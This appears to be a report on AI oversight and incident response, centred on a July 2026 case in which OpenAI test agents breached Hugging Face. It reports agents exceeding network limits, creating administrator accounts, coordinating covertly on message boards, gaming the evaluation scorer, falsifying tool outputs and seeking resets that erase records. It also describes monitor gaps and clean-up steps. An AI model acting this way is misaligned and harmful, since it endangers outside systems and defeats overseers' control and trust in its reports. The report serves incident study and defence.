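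When an AI screens transcripts, people can find out how much it missed only by reading a sample of those it didn't flag. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen the contractor exchanges that had run without biology safeguards. Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read all 62 of the others and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the safety testing. The Next Web describes no similar sample of the transcripts Claude didn't flag.

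If nine out of ten disagreements favour release, the team should suspect bias, but a lenient grader would produce the same pattern. To investigate further, the team can use the method from the mislabelling experiments, giving the AI the same transcripts twice with opposite statements about what will happen to the grades. If the grades change, the AI is responding to the stated consequences. Unchanged grades are only modest reassurance, because the AI may recognise the test.

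Regrading also can't show whether the tests were any good. If an AI wrote the test code and left out the difficult cases, people could agree with all 1,000 grades and still know little about the model.

### Outside assessors with a desk in the building

People who work for the developer may also want the model released, so an outside view is useful. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The Trust can also request a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

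Outside reviews can find serious weaknesses. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. But METR published its review in May, three months after the release of Opus 4.6, which was too late to influence the release decision.

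Assessors who work inside a company could notice problems earlier. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI says it has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but embedded assessors can also examine how the company works.

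| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff; other evaluators have less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI may ask for a delay |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information |

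*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives more of Anthropic's terms for METR. METR's staff have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The categories for redaction include customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

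Anthropic's terms give one team deeper access and leave less room to hold back its findings. OpenAI's arrangement involves four organisations, which makes it less dependent on any one assessor's judgement. The possible delay matters most for a release, because a warning that appears a month later can't inform the decision. "Confidential information" could also cover a great deal, so a statement like the one in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) would help readers. After a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no undisclosed redactions had been important to its conclusions.

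Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants, and that METR is too close to the company. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms. The lack of a veto answers part of the complaint, and METR's critical review in May suggests that it is willing to disagree. But six people can't check everything, and they have no power to stop a release. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds a point from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. (Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic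 about becoming an evaluator.)

### A release the developer can take back

Even good evidence can be wrong, so the first release should be small. Anthropic's review of Model 2 before internal use was shorter than the review it does before a public release, and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic therefore began with a limited internal deployment in places with better controls. Axios reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 publicly. But its staff use the model heavily, so the decision to deploy it internally needed as much care with evidence as a public release would.

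A public release can have stages too. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone but restricts Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, to vetted users. A developer can also withdraw a model while it runs only on computers that the developer or its partners control. As Willison (2026) recounts, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

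The reason in that case was legal, but a developer could do the same if it found that an AI had distorted the evidence for a release. The developer should decide beforehand what finding would trigger a withdrawal, who can order it without waiting for a meeting, and how customers will keep working without the model. If customers have no alternative, executives will find it much harder to withdraw the model and may look for reasons to trust the original grades.

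## Stopping an AI and removing what it left behind

Withdrawing a model stops it from doing anything new, but the accounts its agents created, the settings they changed and the files they saved on other machines remain. Anyone who finds an agent doing unapproved work therefore has to clean these up as well as switch the agent off. The order matters because some steps destroy information that later steps need.

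1. Stop the workload. Suspend the agent and anything it started, but don't delete them.
2. Preserve the records. Copy logs, transcripts, settings and stored files to a place where no agent can write.
3. Cut access. Disable the agent's accounts and credentials, and close its connections to shared services.
4. Find everything the agent changed, working forward from its first unapproved action, which may be weeks before the first alert.
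5. Rebuild the affected systems from a known-good state.
6. Replace every credential the agent could have read.
7. Restart only after named people confirm that the system meets written conditions.

Responders sometimes have to change this order. If data is leaving while they work, they should close the connection before copying any logs. Credentials appear twice in the order because responders must revoke old ones immediately but wait until after the rebuild to issue new ones. If an engineer puts a new password on a machine that an agent still controls, the agent can read that one too.

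### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI had not given them internet access or permission to communicate with each other, but they got around both limits through an internal package service, from which they could download software.

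In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

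The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The late-May entry also draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Signal or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response don't learn of the board |
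| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package service and create two accounts | None |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that a stop isn't required |
| 4–5 July | The service fails; after another alert, responders find an unauthorised lasting account and changed settings | They take the service offline, preserve its storage, revoke the agents' credentials and start to rebuild |
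| 7 July | | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects them and cuts them off |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual account activity; agents on a different model regain administrator access | Responders begin to stop ExploitGym runs |
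| 20 July | Evidence links OpenAI's agents to the breach | OpenAI informs Hugging Face, removes accounts and message boards, and cuts network access |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The people who investigated the June alert found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route through the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why on-call staff then let the run continue. They may have thought that tracing the alert to ExploitGym explained it, since an attack test would naturally produce activity that looks like an attack. As CyberScoop points out, OpenAI took the service offline only after it failed a week later.

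The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although one of the company's teams had seen activity on it in May and responders had identified it on 27 June. They treated the problem mainly as a compromised service and handled that part fairly well. They preserved the storage, blocked the known route to administrator access, stopped giving new workloads a shared credential, and reported the flaw to the software's vendor.

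They restarted too early, running the same model on the same evaluation with a rebuilt version of the same service still within reach. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through that service had failed, which could have looked like proof that the repair worked. At 00:06 on 8 July, the agents succeeded by a different route.

A written restart condition could have prevented this if it had covered the reason for the agents' behaviour as well as the damage. For example, OpenAI could have required someone to explain why agents in a test had sought administrator access to a package service. That person would have had to read the agents' transcripts and would probably have found the message board.

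The agents worked much faster than the people responding to them. At Hugging Face, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

### The hours after the 19 July alert

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a system where OpenAI stores them. Some were credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 agents controlled an underlying machine, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

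The agents also interfered with the evaluation while it was running. According to OpenAI, at 16:50 an agent replaced a session in its live challenge with one it controlled. Ten minutes later, it took over the points through which other agents connected to the challenge. At 17:34, three minutes before the stop, an agent solved the challenge OpenAI had actually set. Any scores from that environment on that day are suspect, whatever the agents intended.

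In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used as message boards, and shut down six workloads that agents had started. They erased and reinstalled the machines they knew agents had compromised, and began rebuilding all of the affected group of machines, its database and its storage. They later removed the package service from the research environment.

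The agents had kept files in an outside company's storage account, and OpenAI saved a copy before removing the public copies. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files and called the company, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach. If OpenAI had deleted the files without saving a copy, it might have taken much longer to realise that both companies were investigating the same incident.

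### What a partial clean-up leaves

The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July ran on a different model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. They used material that earlier agents had left in shared storage, including a signing key, which is a secret that a system uses to mark credentials as genuine. Deleting accounts doesn't shut out anyone who has a copy of the key, because they can make new credentials that the system will accept until responders replace the key.

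When OpenAI rebuilt the service on 5 and 6 July, it kept the model, which had been trained while an earlier message board existed. Its agents set up another board within two days of the restart. On 19 July a different model was running, but OpenAI had still not removed the leftover key material.

| Clean-up step | What may remain | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the agent's account | Other accounts and keys that the agent created with it | Logs of everything the account created or read |
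| Reset the agent's conversation | Notes, files and scheduled tasks outside the conversation | Shared storage and each machine's list of tasks |
| Replace the model | All of the above, where the next model can find it | Everything the new model will be able to read |
| Rebuild the machines | Credentials stored elsewhere, and habits the model learned in training | Outside services, and transcripts from training |

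A scheduled task is an instruction to run a program at a set time. If an agent sets one up to tidy a folder at 02:00 every night, the task will still run after someone closes the agent's session. This counts as persistence even if the agent had a good reason to create the task.

Resetting an agent can also destroy evidence. In the ExploitGym runs, a reset returned an agent to an earlier state and wiped recent activity from its transcript, but its messages on the board remained. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents deliberately tried to trigger resets, apparently without success. An engineer who resets a misbehaving agent before copying its transcript would cause the kind of reset those agents sought and lose the record of its recent activity.

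Saved notes let one agent continue another's work. The agent that set up the main message board gave a file of its research to a later agent with the same task, and the later agent then directed hundreds of others. Responders should copy notes like these for investigators before deleting them. After that, no working agent should be able to read the notes or the copies.

The choice of a known-good state depends on when the first unapproved change happened. Agents first wrote a file to OpenAI's package service on 20 April and posted the first message on 12 May. A backup from 25 June would predate both administrator accounts but could contain six weeks of agents' notes.

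Responders cannot easily tell when they have found every change. OpenAI describes responders finding one unauthorised account on 5 July, but its list of events includes two, which agents had created nine minutes apart. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running, with little traffic.

A team can estimate what it has missed by searching twice with independent methods. Suppose one group reads the logs and finds a accounts that an agent created, another inspects the live system and finds b, and both find the same m. The estimated total is

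a × b / m

If one group finds 15 accounts and the other finds 16, with 12 in common, they have found 19 in all, and the estimated total is 20. If only eight are in common, they have found 23, but the estimated total is about 30, so they need to keep looking. The estimate will be too low if both methods tend to miss the same accounts, for example because an agent hid some of them from both the logs and the live system.

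Replacing credentials can take longer than any other step. At ten minutes each, replacing 956 secrets would take about 160 hours of work. A company can shorten this by automating the replacement and rehearsing it, but someone still has to check which programs stop working afterwards. Replacing only the secrets an agent is known to have used is quicker but much less safe, because it may have read others and saved them for later.

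### The agents' motive and the unsolvable tasks

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions and were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how to produce the required answer for any task, but they believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it in the intended way.

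By August, OpenAI's account was closer to this. It still called looking up solutions a primary driver, but added that many agents had continued the attack days after they had the right answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check the agents were worried about, so the attack brought "no improvement on evaluation score". Keeping test answers off the internet would do little to stop an agent that already has the answer and wants to know how it will be graded.

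In both accounts, tasks that the agents couldn't solve play an important role. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate from ExploitGym's developers, that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. The two figures measure different things, since a model can sometimes get the right answer in an unintended way.

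An impossible task doesn't excuse the agents. Many recognised that they were acting outside their task, and some refused to take part for that reason. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. Removing broken tasks will take away one strong reason for agents to cheat, but a developer can't find every broken task in advance, and ordinary work also contains impossible requests.

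The two accounts also differ about tampering with records. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they received. All the falsifications were small, obvious tests, and Redwood Research adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The two statements may concern different runs or logs. Either way, responders should compare an agent's transcript with records from systems that the agent couldn't control.

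OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May warning, the events of 19 July and the company's response. The public account of the clean-up therefore comes from OpenAI, which had help from advisers it hired, including CrowdStrike. The three investigators had six days on site and more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They acknowledge that they can't rule out that the model deceived them.

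### What OpenAI changed

These evaluations lacked many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In a later test, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they had ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on the evaluations in the incident.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. High-risk code must run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network controls, and technical controls are meant to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. The company is training models to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It also paused some training of its newest models intended for release, and the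 largest such training run it had planned was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. However, the company improved the monitor using lessons from this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute has also found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

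### Who may order a stop

The first containment measures came on 20 July, 23 days after the alert on 27 June and about eight weeks after the May sighting. On-call staff considered a stop in June and advised against it, so a lack of authority doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the delay. They had no agreed rule about how much evidence was enough to justify a stop.

One way to set the rule is to compare the costs. Let p be the chance that an alert is serious, L the loss that an immediate pause would prevent, and C the cost of pausing. A pause is worthwhile if

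p × L > C, or p > C / L

In an invented example where pausing an evaluation costs $20,000 and would prevent a $4 million loss, responders should pause whenever the chance of a serious problem is above 0.5%. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely during an emergency, but the potential loss is often so much larger than the cost of pausing that responders should have to justify continuing. By the end of the investigation on 27 June, responders already knew that agents were using a shared service in ways nobody had approved. They were unsure only how serious the problem was.

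OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. It aims to have its monitoring system notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had covered the alert on 19 July, the pause would have come by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert.

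The drawback is the cost of false alarms. At $20,000 each, 20 unnecessary pauses a month would cost $400,000, and managers would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. A better response is to make pausing cheaper, for example by saving a run's progress so that the run can resume where it stopped.

Stopping should also be easier than restarting. A company might divide the authority like this:

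| Situation | Who decides | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| One credible sign that an agent has crossed a boundary | Anyone on call, alone | Pause that run |
| An account, key or setting that nobody can explain | The security engineer on call, alone | Pause every run that can reach the same systems |
| Signs of harm outside the company | The security engineer on call, alone | Pause all use of the model and alert senior leaders and the people affected |
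| A request to restart | Two named people who don't depend on the run's results | Approve it in writing, or refuse |

The owner of an evaluation can explain what it normally does, but shouldn't be able to overrule a pause. Responders shouldn't dismiss an alert based on the agent's own explanation. If they do dismiss one, they should record why and what they found, and the next team to see something odd in the same system should read that record before starting work. In OpenAI's case, the responders on 5 July would have learned about the message board from such a record.

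Rules based on monitoring don't help with an agent that nobody monitors. People at Anthropic noticed the unlogged agent on a sensitive cluster only because an agent it had started deleted other jobs. If it had only created an account or copied a file, they might never have found out. Staff whose work disappears therefore need a direct way to reach the person who can order a stop. Without a log, investigators cleaning up afterwards also have to search every system the agent could reach, because they can't trace its actions.

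### What developers have to report

OpenAI's first public statement did not mention the warning signs from before July. Its staff later revealed at the Black Hat security conference that the activity had begun in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The law gives a company less choice about what to tell the authorities than about what to tell the public.

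| Rules | Loss of control | Weights leaving | First report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable if unauthorised and it results in death or bodily injury | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Largely follows California's definition | Largely follows California's definition | Within 72 hours |
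| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A risk that developers must assess; reportable if it leads to a serious incident | Names self-exfiltration as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach | Within five days for such a breach |

The injury requirement leaves a large gap in the American laws. If a model copied its weights to someone else's computers and nobody was hurt, the copying would not by itself be reportable under California's definition. Two other categories might apply. One covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category requires no injury, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

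The Hugging Face incident shows how hard that last category could be to apply. ExploitGym tests the ability to attack software, so the exclusion for tests of deception may not cover it. But the agents mostly tried to deceive an automatic scorer, and lawyers could disagree about whether that counts as deceiving the developer. An agent that openly persuades an engineer to widen its permissions would probably fall outside the category.

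The European code fits the incident better because it also counts cyberattacks involving a model as serious cybersecurity breaches. It gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious harm. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It is less clear how this duty applies to a research model that a company never puts on the market.

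California's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and the European one runs from when the developer learns of the model's involvement. If responders explain away an alert, they may not realise for weeks that they have something to report. A developer should record when each alert arrived, who assessed it and what they knew at the time, so that a regulator can judge whether it should have recognised the incident sooner.
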